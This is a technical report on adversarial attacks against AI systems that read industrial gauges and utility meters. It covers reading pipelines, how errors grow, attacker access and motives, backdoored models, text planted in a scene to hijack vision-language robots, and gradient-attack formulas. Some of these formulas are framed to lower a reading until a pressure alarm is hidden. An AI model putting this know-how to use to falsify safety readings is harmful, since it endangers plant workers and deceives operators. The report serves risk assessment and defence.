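# Adversarial attacks on AI systems that read gauges and instrument displays

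## What gauge readers do and who might attack them

A gauge reader is a camera and software that turn an image of an instrument into a value. The instrument can be a pressure gauge, a thermometer, a level glass, a household meter or a panel of digits. These instruments display their measurements but don't transmit them, so plants and utilities use gauge readers to get the measurements into their computers. An adversarial attack is a deliberate alteration that makes such software give a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks on other tasks, such as recognising road signs. Gauge readers use the same kinds of model, so they probably share some of the weaknesses, but hardly anyone has checked. The only direct test found so far is in *Confusion-aware adversarial training method for water meter reading recognition* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The other evidence comes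 from similar tasks, and some of it applies to gauges much better than the rest.

### Instruments without a data connection

Industrial plants are full of dials. *Under pressure* (2024), a paper on software that lets robots read gauges, states that "the vast majority of gauges are still analog". Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, reports that most instruments in nuclear plants, both on the control panels and out in the field, are analogue. Age is only part of the reason instruments have to be read by eye, since plenty of electronic ones have no data output either. *Vector Detection Network* (2021), another paper on meter-reading robots, lists LED displays as well as pointers among the instruments that people can only read by eye.

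A transmitter, a sensor that sends its measurement electronically, would make the camera unnecessary, but somebody would have to buy one for every instrument, fit it and connect it to a network. Many electricity meters lack one. Salomon, Laroca and Menotti (2022), in *Image-Based Automatic Dial Meter Reading in Unconstrained Scenarios*, worked with Copel, a power company in the Brazilian state of Paraná that makes more than 4 million meter readings a month, almost all on meters that cannot send their readings electronically. They estimate that 850,000 of those readings come from meters with dials. Replacing the meters is expensive and slow, while photographing them requires no change to the meter.

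Without an automated gauge reader, workers walk around the plant and write down the readings. *Reduce Plant Personnel Burden by Using Camera-Based Analog Gauge Position Readers*, from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lists problems with these rounds in nuclear plants: they take up staff time, reading some gauges exposes workers to radiation, and no data is collected between rounds. These are good reasons to install cameras, but a plant that does so may stop sending the person who would have noticed something odd stuck to the dial.

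### Fixed cameras, robots and photographs

The simplest arrangement is a camera bolted in front of one or more gauges. In a demonstration at Idaho National Laboratory, the software read a gauge accurately at angles of up to 45 degrees, and it could read up to 20 gauges at a time with enough resolution and zoom. Because a fixed camera points at the same scene every day, changes in the scene should be easier to spot. But when one camera covers 20 gauges, a scratched lens or hijacked cable can spoil all 20 readings at once.

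Inspection robots and drones carry the camera to the instrument. Google DeepMind (2026) presented instrument reading as a main use of its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The need came from Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot Spot visits thermometers, pressure gauges and chemical sight glasses around a facility. A robot stops in a slightly different place on each visit, so an attack that works from one angle may fail the next time. But the robot is also a networked computer that moves through areas where many people work, so attackers may be able to reach it over the network or in person.

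In the third arrangement, which utilities use, somebody photographs the meter with a phone. Copel employees took the 5,000 images that Salomon and colleagues published, mostly with cheap phone cameras, and the company compressed them to an average of 60 kilobytes. Glare, dirt, rust and awkward angles are normal in such pictures. Salomon and colleagues also want to let customers read their own meters through an app. That would be a large change for security, because it would give customers, who gain from a low reading, control of the scene, the camera and the image file.

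### Who acts on the value

In an invented example, a pressure gauge has a scale from 0 to 10 bar, an alarm limit at 8, and a needle at 8.6. The gauge reader photographs the gauge, calculates the reading of 8.6 and adds a timestamp. According to Roboflow's *Analog Gauge Reading AI*, a vendor's description of its own product, the reading then goes to the historian, a database of time-stamped plant measurements, and to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor the plant on screens. A reading that breaches a limit can raise a control-room alarm or open a maintenance work order.

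If the gauge reader returns 6.2 instead, no alarm sounds, no work order opens, and the entry in the historian looks like any other.

The harm from a false reading depends on who uses it. One false value will hardly mislead a maintenance planner who looks at a monthly trend, so an attacker would have to keep the error going for weeks. A control-room operator acts within minutes but usually has other instruments to check. In billing, a false reading changes what the customer owes, and a dishonest customer can try again the next month. A false reading is most dangerous when it triggers an action with no person checking it, because a false high reading could stop a process and a false normal one could let it run when it should stop. Judging by vendors' and researchers' descriptions, most gauge readers do not have that role today, but the nuclear industry is considering it. In *Considerations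 regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) examine what it would take to use such software in safety-related or risk-significant applications.

### The vocabulary of attacks

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x and a model F, the attacker looks for a change δ, called the perturbation, that moves the model's output F(x + δ) as far as possible from F(x). The size of δ must stay below a limit ε so that people do not notice the change. The altered image x + δ is the adversarial example. In the survey's illustration, a model is 98.23% confident that a photograph shows a robin. Changing each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255 makes the model put the picture in a different category, though it looks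 the same to a person.

Most of this literature is about classification. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on military uses, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues define an adversarial attack by the misclassification it causes. A gauge reader outputs a number, so the definition needs some adjusting. The usual score, attack success rate, is the share of altered images that the model gets wrong. By that measure, a gauge reading that is off by 0.1 bar would count as a success, though it would matter to nobody. An error matters only if it puts the reading on the wrong side of a limit that someone acts on.

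An untargeted attack only has to make the model err, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output, such as 6.2 bar when the needle stands at 8.6. Guo and colleagues note that targeted attacks require a finer understanding of the model. Hiding a dangerous pressure requires a targeted attack, or at least one that reliably lowers the reading. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can use an untargeted attack, although a wildly wrong reading is the easiest kind to notice.

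Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full design and parameters, and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker can still send many images and learn from the outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same image fools the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

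A grey-box attack is probably the realistic case for many gauge readers. Salomon and colleagues built their best meter reader on YOLOv4, and Liu and colleagues used YOLOv11 as their baseline. Both belong to a family of object detectors that anyone can download, so an outsider could reasonably guess the design and train a stand-in. For gauges, it is an open question whether an image that fools the stand-in would also fool the plant's model.

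### What an attacker can reach

Knowledge of the model is of little use to an attacker who can't change its input. The practical way for a plant or utility to sort threats is therefore by what each person could tamper with.

Many people could attack a gauge reader without computer access because they can get near the instrument and its surroundings. They include contractors, cleaners, visitors and, for household meters, the customer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, collects examples from other tasks in which researchers printed patterns on clothing, projected textures onto traffic signs, disguised patches as road stains, or steered laser patterns onto signs in real time. These attacks have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, unlike attacks that alter stored pixels. Written words can also work if the gauge reader is a vision-language model,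 which takes images and text and answers in text. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that text placed in the surroundings can take over the decisions of robots and other camera-guided machines without hacking their software. Its examples are vehicles and drones that obey signs, which is quite different from misreading a thermometer.

The camera is a smaller target, but an exposed one. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a physical attack in which a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover produces a streak in the image. Earlier attacks of this type used a printed sticker on the lens, which an inspector would immediately find suspicious, whereas a scratch looks like ordinary wear. The experiments did not involve gauges, but a scratch would raise even less suspicion in a dusty plant than on a car. If the camera is mounted on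 a robot, the robot's security also matters. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, describes a flaw in several Unitree robot models that let an attacker within radio range take full control of the robot, and then possibly of others nearby. An attacker with that much control could change the image or the reading directly, without having to fool an AI model.

An attacker needs network access or physical access to the cable to reach the image link between the camera and the software. The classic attack is replay, in which the attacker records data from a normal hour and plays it back while something abnormal happens. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) describes attackers who alter or replay transmitted data to hide a change in an industrial robot's physical movement, and it proposes checking the data against an independent camera. A gauge reader's data already comes from the camera, so the plant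 would need some other measurement to check it against.

Finally, an attacker could tamper with the model or its training data through an insider, a compromised supplier or a poisoned public dataset. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article paid for by the security vendor VicOne, describes BadNets, a 2017 demonstration in which a model worked normally until a hidden trigger appeared in the image, then mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A gauge reader with such a backdoor would likewise pass its acceptance tests. VicOne has a commercial interest in the threat, but BadNets is well-established research, and its relevance to gauges is a fairly safe inference from the shared technology.

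### Motives

An attacker might want to conceal a dangerous state, either to cover up neglect or to let damage develop. Others might want to cause a false alarm that shuts a process down, and a customer might want a lower bill.

Only the last of these has any documentation, and even that is indirect. Salomon and colleagues cite the Brazilian regulator's annual report for 2019, which attributes about 46% of the company's non-technical losses (electricity lost for reasons other than the physics of the grid) to a group of causes that includes theft, meter tampering, broken meters, and mistakes in reading and billing. Non-technical losses come to 33.3 terawatt-hours a year, or 6.6% of the electricity generated. So people do tamper with meters for money, but the share of losses this causes is unclear. None of this shows that anyone has tried to fool the software that reads the photograph, and there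 is not much reason to while the old methods still work.

The search found no case involving a gauge reader for either of the other two motives. Both deserve attention because of the harm such attacks could cause, but plant operators should not quote a probability for either.

### Faults, misreadings and attacks

In the earlier example, the log records 6.2 bar while the true pressure is 8.6. The gauge may be broken, with its needle stuck at 6.2, the software may have misread a working gauge, or somebody may have caused the error deliberately. The entry in the historian looks the same in all three cases.

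The stored image shows whether the software made the error. If the needle in the image is at 6.2, the software read it correctly, and either the instrument is faulty or someone has replaced the image. Instrument faults are common enough: Salomon and colleagues mention misaligned dials and pointers that no longer work, and Roboflow advertises that its product flags stuck needles. If the needle in the image is at 8.6, the software misread it, and the cause is harder to determine.

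Gauge readers can make mistakes for many reasons even when nobody is attacking them. *Under pressure* reports a relative error of less than 2% but still warns of reflections and dirt on the glass. Tilted photographs also bias readings. Liu, Lu and Liu (2025), in *基于特征间几何约束的指针仪表读数识别方法*, a Chinese paper on reading pointer instruments, corrected for the geometry and reduced the average error on one type of thermometer to 0.23 °C and the largest to 0.7 °C. General-purpose models have had more trouble. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, showed versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 videos of circular, linear and Vernier scales in motion, and found the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring under those test conditions.

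The size of a reading error is weak evidence of whether someone caused it deliberately. In Salomon and colleagues' tests of their best detector, 80% of the reading errors were on the last dial, which counts single units. An error in a leading digit is therefore more suspicious, but an attacker who knows this can cause small errors over a long period instead. The image rarely shows whether interference was deliberate. Glare from a window looks the same as glare from a lamp that someone has moved, and a lens worn by use looks the same as one scratched on purpose. Telling them apart requires access records, maintenance history and an on-site inspection.

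Alterations also differ in whether they deceive people or only the software. A bent needle or a swapped dial face deceives everyone, including an engineer who studies the stored photograph. Most ordinary meter fraud is of this kind, and only a second measurement will expose it. An adversarial example leaves the dial legible to a person. It can be in plain sight, such as a printed patch or a sign with a written command, but people don't take it for part of the measurement. Someone who compares a sample of images with the logged values by eye will catch this sort of alteration, provided the images are genuine.

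### Direct tests and incidents

Liu and colleagues attacked a water-meter reader to find its weaknesses and improve it, focusing on pairs of digits with similar shapes. They adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box method that repeatedly makes small pixel changes that increase the model's error, keeping the result within a permitted limit. Ordinary PGD is poorly suited to digit readers because the model must both locate and identify each digit, and the attack disturbs both, making the box around the digit jitter. Their version pushes the model from one digit towards its lookalike, leaves the location mostly unchanged, and constrains the changes to fit the shapes of the digits.

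Their attack succeeded 9.66 percentage points more often than ordinary PGD and displaced the boxes much less. For defence, they retrained the model with a modified version of TRADES, a method that weighs accuracy on clean images against stability on perturbed ones. Their version puts extra weight on the confusable pairs. Under their own attack, it performed 2.46 percentage points better than plain TRADES. Its accuracy on single digits was 2.5 points higher than that of a YOLOv11 model with standard training.

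An operator cannot use these differences between methods to estimate how often an attack would succeed. The experiment does show that a targeted attack on a meter reader can work when the attacker has the model and can edit the pixels. The attack can also leave the digit boxes nearly undisturbed, which weakens any check that relies on misplaced boxes. The result does not extend to needles, because a needle's angle is a continuous quantity and has no lookalike digit for it to be mistaken for. Success on stored pixels also does not show that a print or a light in front of a real meter would have the same effect.

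*Research on Adversarial Examples Defense Method for Power Inspection Object Detection* (Li, Xu and Lyu, 2025) is the closest related work in industry. It trained a detector for power-line inspection to withstand several attacks and tested it on images of insulators. The detector finds objects but does not read values.

Searches of the web and of preprints on 4 December 2026, in English and Chinese, found no other direct test, no attack on a pointer gauge, and no incident in which someone deliberately deceived a gauge reader. The searches were not exhaustive and did not cover the news. Even an exhaustive search that found no incidents would be weak evidence that none had happened, because operators at a plant that logs only the number and discards the image could not tell an attack from a bad reading.

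## How an image becomes a reading, and how errors grow

Most gauge-reading software works in stages, and the size of an error depends on which stage goes wrong. Placing the needle one degree off hardly changes the reading, but misreading the numbers on the dial can make every reading from that gauge wrong by half or more. Judging what an attacker would have to alter, and by how much, therefore requires understanding how the software calculates a reading.

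### The steps from picture to number

The ETH Zürich software described in *Under pressure* is a useful main example because it starts with no information about the gauge. It has to work out the range and unit from the picture, so it includes steps that other gauge readers skip or replace with stored data.

The software first finds the gauges. An object detector, fine-tuned on about 2,000 labelled gauge images, draws a box around each one, and the software crops the picture to that box. This step worked on every test image, but it can fail completely in worse conditions. *Enhancing the quality of gauge images captured in smoke and haze scenes* (2026) describes a trial in which a gauge reader from the German Aerospace Center found no gauge in three smoky pictures. After a neural network cleared up the images, the same software found and read the gauges.

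The next step corrects the perspective. A round dial looks like an ellipse from the side, which distorts the angles. For example, a gauge might have a scale from 0 to 10 bar that runs over 270 degrees, with the gap at the bottom. If the camera stood 45 degrees to one side and the software measured angles in the uncorrected picture, it would read 8 bar as about 7.7 bar. The ETH software avoids this by using a keypoint model to find the notches along the scale, including the first and the last, and fitting an ellipse through them, which requires at least five notches. It then measures angles along the ellipse. It also straightens the picture and turns it upright so that the numbers are easier to read. On gauges that were both angled and rotated, the software detected 29% of the scale numbers when it turned the picture upright and none when it didn't.

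A segmentation model marks the needle's pixels, and the software fits a straight line through them. The line crosses the ellipse at two points, one near the tip and one near the tail. The software takes the crossing that lies on the needle. If that doesn't settle it, the software takes the crossing closer to an end of the needle, because the tip usually reaches nearer to the scale than the tail does. A wrong choice turns the detected direction of the needle by roughly 180 degrees, so on the 0–10 bar gauge, 8 bar would become about 1.3.

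Optical character recognition (OCR) then reads the text on the dial. The software keeps any text it can interpret as a number and assigns each number to the nearest point on the ellipse, which gives a list of angles and their values. Many gauges have two rings of numbers, so the software separates the numbers inside the ellipse from those outside and treats them as two scales. Finally, it fits a straight line relating angle to value and uses that line to convert the needle's angle into a reading.

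### The formula and a worked example

If the software knows the values at both ends of the scale, the last step comes down to one formula:

v = v_min + (θ − θ_min)/(θ_max − θ_min) × (v_max − v_min)

θ is the angle of the needle, θ_min and θ_max are the angles of the lowest and highest marks, and v_min and v_max are the values printed there. The fraction is the needle's position along the scale, and the last bracket is the span.

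The scale on the 0–10 bar gauge spans 270 degrees, so each bar takes up 27 degrees. At 8 bar the needle is 216 degrees from the zero mark, and 216/270 × 10 = 8. To get a reading of 6 bar instead, an attacker who could affect only the needle step would have to make the software place the needle at 162 degrees, an error of 54 degrees.

In the earlier example, changing the reading from 8.6 bar to 6.2 bar requires a shift of about 65 degrees, but a shift of just over 16 degrees would be enough to hide an alarm, because it would bring the reading below the alarm limit of 8 bar.

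An error in the scale, by contrast, multiplies every reading by the same factor. If the software finds the needle correctly at 216 degrees but takes the scale as 0–16 bar, it reports 12.8 bar. Every other reading is also 1.6 times too high, so the alarm sounds whenever the true pressure passes 5 bar. Taking the scale as 0–6 bar is more dangerous, because a true 8.6 would come out as 5.2 and no pressure on the gauge could reach the alarm limit. This kind of error disappears at zero, so a technician who checks the gauge reader on a depressurised line will see a correct reading.

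When the software misplaces the mark at either end of the scale, the size of the error depends on where the needle is. If it puts the 10 bar mark 27 degrees too far along, 8 bar reads as 7.3 and 2 bar as 1.8. If it puts the zero mark 27 degrees too far along, 8 bar reads as 7.8 and 2 bar as 1.1.

The table sorts the possible errors at each step by their effect on the reading.

| Step | Shifts the reading | Rescales every reading | Gives no reading |
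|---|---|---|---|
| Find the instrument | A loose crop, usually with little effect | A neighbouring gauge with a different range | Smoke or glare hides the gauge |
| Correct the perspective | A slightly wrong ellipse; the shift varies along the scale | A misplaced end mark, in readers that calculate from the end marks | Fewer than five notches found |
| Locate the needle | A tilted line or a shadow (small); tail mistaken for tip (large) | None | The needle blends into the dial |
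| Read the labels and unit | A number placed slightly off its mark | Lost decimal points, the wrong unit, or numbers from another scale | Fewer than two numbers found |
| Fit the scale | Small errors in label positions | Most labels wrong in the same way | Too few labels for a line |
| Interpolate | Rounding | None on an even scale; uneven errors if the real scale is not linear | The needle line misses the ellipse |

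A missing reading is the least harmful outcome if somebody notices it. Splitting the pipeline into separate steps at least makes it possible to check each step for failure.

### One misread label among many

The ETH software is designed to tolerate misread numbers and numbers unrelated to the scale, such as a serial number. It does this with RANSAC (random sample consensus), an old and widely used fitting method. Here, RANSAC repeatedly picks enough points at random to draw a line and counts how many of the other points lie close to it. It then keeps the line with the most points nearby and ignores the points that are far from it.

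Suppose the 0–10 bar gauge has labels at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and OCR reads the 8 as a 3. An ordinary least-squares line through all six points gives 6.5 bar when the needle stands at 8, which is low enough to hide an alarm. RANSAC finds five labels that fit a line exactly, drops the misread one, and returns 8.0 bar.

The protection works only if enough labels are read correctly to identify a wrong one. With two labels, a line passes through both whether they are right or wrong. With three labels and one misreading, each pair fits its own line, and nothing in the fit shows which pair is right. Identifying one misread label takes at least four labels. This is a real weakness because the ETH software detected on average only 33% of the scale numbers in pictures taken from the front, or about two out of six, and 18% in pictures taken at an angle.

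RANSAC also can't help when the labels are wrong in the same way. The text model in *Under pressure* doesn't recognise decimal points or minus signs. On a dial marked 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, it could miss every decimal point and the labels would still agree perfectly with each other, making the reading ten times too high. An attacker who alters one number on a dial that is otherwise read correctly should achieve nothing, but a consistent change to most of the numbers would pass the fit. Nobody has tested this on a gauge reader, but it follows from how the fit works.

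The measured results confirm that the labels are the weak point. In front-facing pictures, the OCR step ruined or prevented the reading in 40% of cases, against 5% for the ellipse and 2.5% for the needle. When OCR got at least two labels right, the average error was 1.15% of the span. Across all front-facing pictures that produced a value, the average was 444% of the span, or about 44 bar on a 0–10 bar gauge. A few absurd values probably account for much of that average. These are easy to notice, so misreadings that fall inside the normal range are the greater concern.

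### Other ways to find the scale

Many gauge readers avoid OCR by getting the range from a person or a file. *Learning to Read Analog Gauges from Synthetic Data* (Leon-Alcazar, Trigui and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses just two neural networks. The first labels each pixel as background, gauge or needle. The second uses the picture and those labels to estimate the angles of the scale's start, the scale's end and the needle tip. The system then uses the known range and unit to convert the angles into a value. The team trained both networks on 12,000 computer-generated pictures, with simulated reflections, dust and needle shadows, because real labelled pictures are scarce and plants are reluctant to release them.

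If the software already knows the gauge's range, an attacker can't fool it by making it misread a number on the dial. But one network estimates all three angles, and there are no extra labels to compensate for a mistake. If the network misplaces the end mark, that error carries directly into the reading.

Angles are continuous, so predicting one would normally be a regression problem. Leon-Alcazar and colleagues instead had their network choose among 360 categories, one per degree, because this made training more stable. To such a network, 216 and 162 degrees are two different categories, as a stop sign and a speed limit sign are to a sign recogniser. The large literature on attacking classifiers therefore applies more directly to this design than to one that fits a line through needle pixels. Whether an attack would move the answer by the 54 degrees between those two angles is untested.

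*Vector Detection Network* takes a third approach, detecting the needle directly. Its network maps where needle tips are likely to be and estimates the needle's direction at each one. This removes the separate step of telling tip from tail, although choosing the wrong direction is still one of the network's typical failures. The scale comes from a template, a picture taken earlier from the same spot, on which someone marked the scale points and their values. The software matches the new picture to the template, transfers the marked points, and interpolates only between the two points on either side of the needle.

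With local interpolation, one badly placed scale point affects only the readings next to it. The method also suits scales with uneven spacing, but it needs a correct template. If a technician replaces a 0–10 bar gauge with a 0–16 bar one and doesn't update the template, the software will read 8 bar when the new gauge shows 12.8, until someone notices. Anyone who can edit the template file can cause the same error without touching the gauge or the model.

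A more recent reader uses even less of the scale. In *Deep Learning-Based Pointer Meter Reading Recognition for Advancing Manufacturing Digital Transformation Research*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) calculate the value from the needle, the first two main marks and the number printed at the second. They argue that a method with more parameters accumulates more error. That is a fair point about long chains of calculation, but they overlook that extra labels can reveal a misread number. On the 0–10 bar gauge, with main marks every 2 bar, misreading the "2" as a "3" would turn 8 bar into 12. Small errors grow too, because the method extends a short stretch of scale over the whole dial. If the software places the second mark one degree too far along, it reads 8 bar as 7.85. A method that uses both ends of the scale would read 7.97 if it made the same mistake at the far end.

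### How accurate gauge readers are without an attack

Published accuracy figures use several measures that are easy to confuse. An error of 0.1 bar on the 0–10 bar gauge is 2.7 degrees of needle angle and 1% of the span. As a share of the true value, it is 1.25% at 8 bar but 10% at 1 bar. Li and colleagues call this the relative error, while *Under pressure* uses the same term for error as a share of the span. Li and colleagues also report a reference error, which divides the error by the highest value on the scale. This equals the share of the span only if the scale starts at zero. On a thermometer from −40 to 60 °C, an error of 1 °C is 1% of the span and 1.7% of the highest value.

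Leon-Alcazar and colleagues tested their models on 4,813 real pictures of a single gauge, which a robotic arm moved around under five kinds of lighting and distance. Their best model was off by 2.69 degrees on average, or about 0.1 bar on the 0–10 bar gauge. Its average error was 2.29 degrees in good light and 3.20 in dim light. Without the pixel labels from the first network, the error in dim light rose to 14.48 degrees, more than half a bar. So a disturbance that spoils only the first stage may cause considerable error in the second. The best model also read 18 weathered gauges at an industrial site, all to within 2% of the range or two tick marks.

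The labels in test sets can also be wrong. When Leon-Alcazar and colleagues ran their model on an older set of videos by Howells and colleagues, they found that every label in one video was about 42 degrees off, because whoever made the labels had measured from the 2 bar mark instead of the start of the scale. They also noticed that the older method always took the smaller of the two angles between the start mark and the needle. On a 270-degree gauge, that would turn 216 degrees into 144, and 8 bar into 5.3. A bug like this can produce a plausible low reading at high pressure, which is the error an attacker would want.

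Comparisons between methods on these videos need some care. Leon-Alcazar and colleagues claim an improvement of 4.55 degrees, but they compare their own result on corrected labels with the older method's result on the original labels. When both use the original labels, the average errors are 7.30 and 9.49 degrees, an improvement of 2.19. *Under pressure* reports average errors on the same set of 2.01% of the span, against 3.3% for the older method. Its own average leaves out a gauge on which its method produced no reading, while the older method's average includes that gauge. Without it, the older method's average is about 2.9%. The older method also received the range in advance. On another gauge in the set, the ETH software gave no reading in 73.2% of frames. A plant that compares products by average error should therefore ask how many pictures the average leaves out.

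*Vector Detection Network* comes with a dataset of 5,440 pictures containing about 10,000 needles. A third of the pictures come from real sites, a third come from the internet, and a third show meters whose needles the researchers turned by hand. They did this because gauges in service mostly show normal values, and a network trained only on those might do badly on abnormal ones. On a test set in which 40% of the samples were of unfamiliar types, the network scored 0.953 out of 1 for finding needle tips and 0.776 for finding the needles' direction. These scores don't measure the accuracy of the final reading. In one real setting, the complete pipeline's error stayed within 3%, and inspection staff required it to be within 5%.

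Newer specialised readers do better, at least in their developers' tests. Li and colleagues photographed industrial thermometers on a test bench, taking 400 pictures in each of five conditions: normal, blurred, tilted, overexposed and dark. They report an average relative error of 0.92% and an average reference error of 0.26%. The largest reference error on tilted pictures was 1.33%, above the 1% they allowed, while errors in the other difficult conditions were at most 0.57%. On three meters from a public dataset, the largest errors were between 0.22% and 0.87%.

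Gauge readers can be much less accurate in the field than in the laboratory. *DialBench* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites a reader by Liu and Shi with an error of 0.039% of full scale in the laboratory and 0.733% in real scenes. Wang and colleagues consider existing methods fragile under problems such as glare, blur, dirt and tilt, so they collected 10,730 meter pictures with such problems, covering more than 300 dial types. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that specialised readers work well in controlled settings but get worse with clutter, glare and awkward viewpoints. It found that general-purpose models are further behind, with the best of the 24 tested getting both value and unit right in only 25.7% of cases.

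Even 0.733% is only 0.07 bar on the example gauge. An ordinary error of that size could hide a pressure of 8.05 bar from an alarm set at 8 bar, but not a pressure of 8.6 bar. To hide 8.6 bar, an attack on the needle step would have to cause an error about eight times as large. This comparison is rough because 0.733% is an average, and the worst errors could be much larger. Still, good accuracy leaves a margin between ordinary errors and harmful ones, which a plant can use when it sets its alarm limits.

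Some papers instead report the share of correct answers, which can't be compared with the other figures. *Digitization of Analogue Gauges using Computer Vision* (Mutonkole, Ajayi and Isafiade, 2026) states a goal of 0.1 bar precision but treats a 0–10 bar gauge as 11 categories, one for each whole bar, and reports 97.3% accuracy for its best model. For a needle at 8.6 bar, the closest category is 9, so even a reading counted as correct is off by 0.4 bar, or 4% of the span.

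There are other reasons to treat the 97.3% with caution. All 1,848 pictures are altered copies of 33 images, which the team made by editing pictures of three gauges. The team split the copies into training and validation sets only afterwards, so the model had probably trained on near-duplicates of the validation pictures. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the results for each category, which average about 92.5%. The categories are roughly equal in size, so the overall figure should be close to that average. The approach may still be useful, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model would read a gauge it has never seen.

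### Meters with several dials

Household electricity meters with pointers have four or five small dials, and each dial supplies one digit. The size of an error therefore depends on which dial is misread. On a five-dial meter, reading a 3 as a 4 on the last dial adds one unit to the total, and the same mistake on the first dial adds 10,000.

In an earlier study, *Deep Learning for Image-based Automatic Dial Meter Reading*, the team that worked with Copel tested several detectors on this task (Salomon, Laroca and Menotti, 2020). They collected 2,000 pictures with 9,097 dials and kept 400 pictures for testing. The most accurate detector read 93.6% of the dials correctly, but only 75.25% of the meters, because one wrong dial makes the whole reading wrong. Independent errors would give a similar result, about 77% for meters with four dials (0.936⁴) and 72% for meters with five (0.936⁵).

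In 85% of the mistakes, the detector chose a neighbouring digit, typically because the pointer stood right on a mark. Even the researchers sometimes disagreed about such cases. In another 3%, the software read the dial in the wrong direction. This can happen when the printed digits are blurred, because neighbouring dials on these meters turn in opposite directions. A pointer between 7 and 8 is then read as 2 instead of 7.

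The size of the resulting error depends on which dial is misread. About 23.5% of this detector's errors fell on the first dial, and its average error over all test meters was 1,592 units. Since three quarters of the meters had no error, the misread ones were off by about 6,400 units on average. A slightly different detector read fewer meters correctly, 71.75%, but had a lower average error of 1,343 units because it made fewer mistakes on the first dial. The second detector may be the better choice for a power company, and Salomon and colleagues suggest penalising errors on the leading dials more heavily when training future models.

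## Altering the image data or the model behind the camera

An attacker who can edit images after the camera takes them can try to deliberately cause the accidental errors described so far. They might get access by breaking into the camera, the network or the folder where images wait for processing. This is the easiest kind of attack to study because an experiment needs only a model and some image files.

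### The attacker's objective

Write f(x) for the reading that the software returns for picture x. On the example gauge the needle stands at 8.6 bar, and the attacker wants the software to return 6.2. The task is to find a perturbation δ that does the following:

minimise |f(x + δ) − 6.2|, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the full range.

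An attacker who only wants to hide the alarm doesn't need to reach exactly 6.2. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, turned the problem around to suit such cases. They fix the shift in advance and look for the smallest change that produces it. For an attacker who wants a lower reading, that becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, with f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − t

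Here ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and t is the required shift, just over 0.6 bar in the example. The second version is more useful to a plant because it starts from a harmful error and measures the tampering needed to cause it.

### One step or many

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training, but they adjust the model's parameters and leave the picture alone. The attacker does the opposite. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

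x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), v\*))

v\* is the reading the attacker wants, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from it. ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss, and "sign" keeps only its direction at each pixel. Every pixel therefore gets brighter or darker by the full ε, whichever should bring the output closer to v\*.

Tiny changes can add up because a picture has so many pixels. In an invented example, a picture has 40,000 pixels, and changing any one by a single brightness level moves the reading by 0.00001 bar. Changing every pixel by 4 levels, each in whichever direction lowers the reading, moves it by 1.6 bar, from 8.6 to 7.0. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.008 bar. A model could therefore read a grainy picture correctly and still misread one with carefully chosen noise.

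Real networks don't respond in such a simple way, and the gradient becomes out of date as the picture changes. The iterated method therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient before each one:

x′₀ = x

x′ₘ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₘ − α · sign(∇ℓ(x′ₘ)))

"Clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Meng and colleagues' loss, rewritten to lower the reading, is ℓ(x′) = max{f(x′) − (f(x) − t), 0}. It reaches zero once the reading has dropped by t, so the attack stops there instead of pushing the reading down to an absurd value. The projected gradient descent attack on the water-meter reader is the same type of attack.

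The attacker needs a gradient that runs from the pixels to the reading, and many gauge readers don't provide one. The ETH Zürich software, for example, crops the picture and fits the scale by picking labels at random. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, had this problem with systems that find a person, crop the picture and then locate the joints. They couldn't calculate a gradient through the cropping step, so they attacked only the network that finds the person. Against the ETH software, an attacker would probably have to pick one network, such as the one that marks the needle, and hope that the error carries through the later steps.

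### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the category the model assigns to the image. A model that predicts a number has no categories, so the evaluator has to choose a shift in the reading, t, that is big enough to matter. The evaluator also has to choose t for models that pick from 360 one-degree categories, because moving to the next category changes the example reading by only 0.04 bar.

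The right value of t depends on where the needle is. Hiding a pressure of 9.5 bar, for example, would take a shift of more than 1.5. The direction also matters, because an attack that raises the reading would set off the alarm. A plant that commissions a robustness test should therefore ask for the full range of shifts, up and down, as well as a success rate.

Meng and colleagues tested their methods on models of two kinds that estimated a person's drowsiness or reaction time from recordings of brain activity. They set the target shift, t, at 0.2, which is large given that the models' average outputs were between about 0.24 and 0.54. The attacks reached that shift in 99% to 100% of cases, while random noise of similar size never did. Perturbations made for one kind of model also shifted the other's output, though by less. These results show that a model isn't protected from attack just because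 it predicts a number. But the models were small and the inputs weren't pictures, so the success rates don't carry over to gauges.

### Attacks on models that find keypoints

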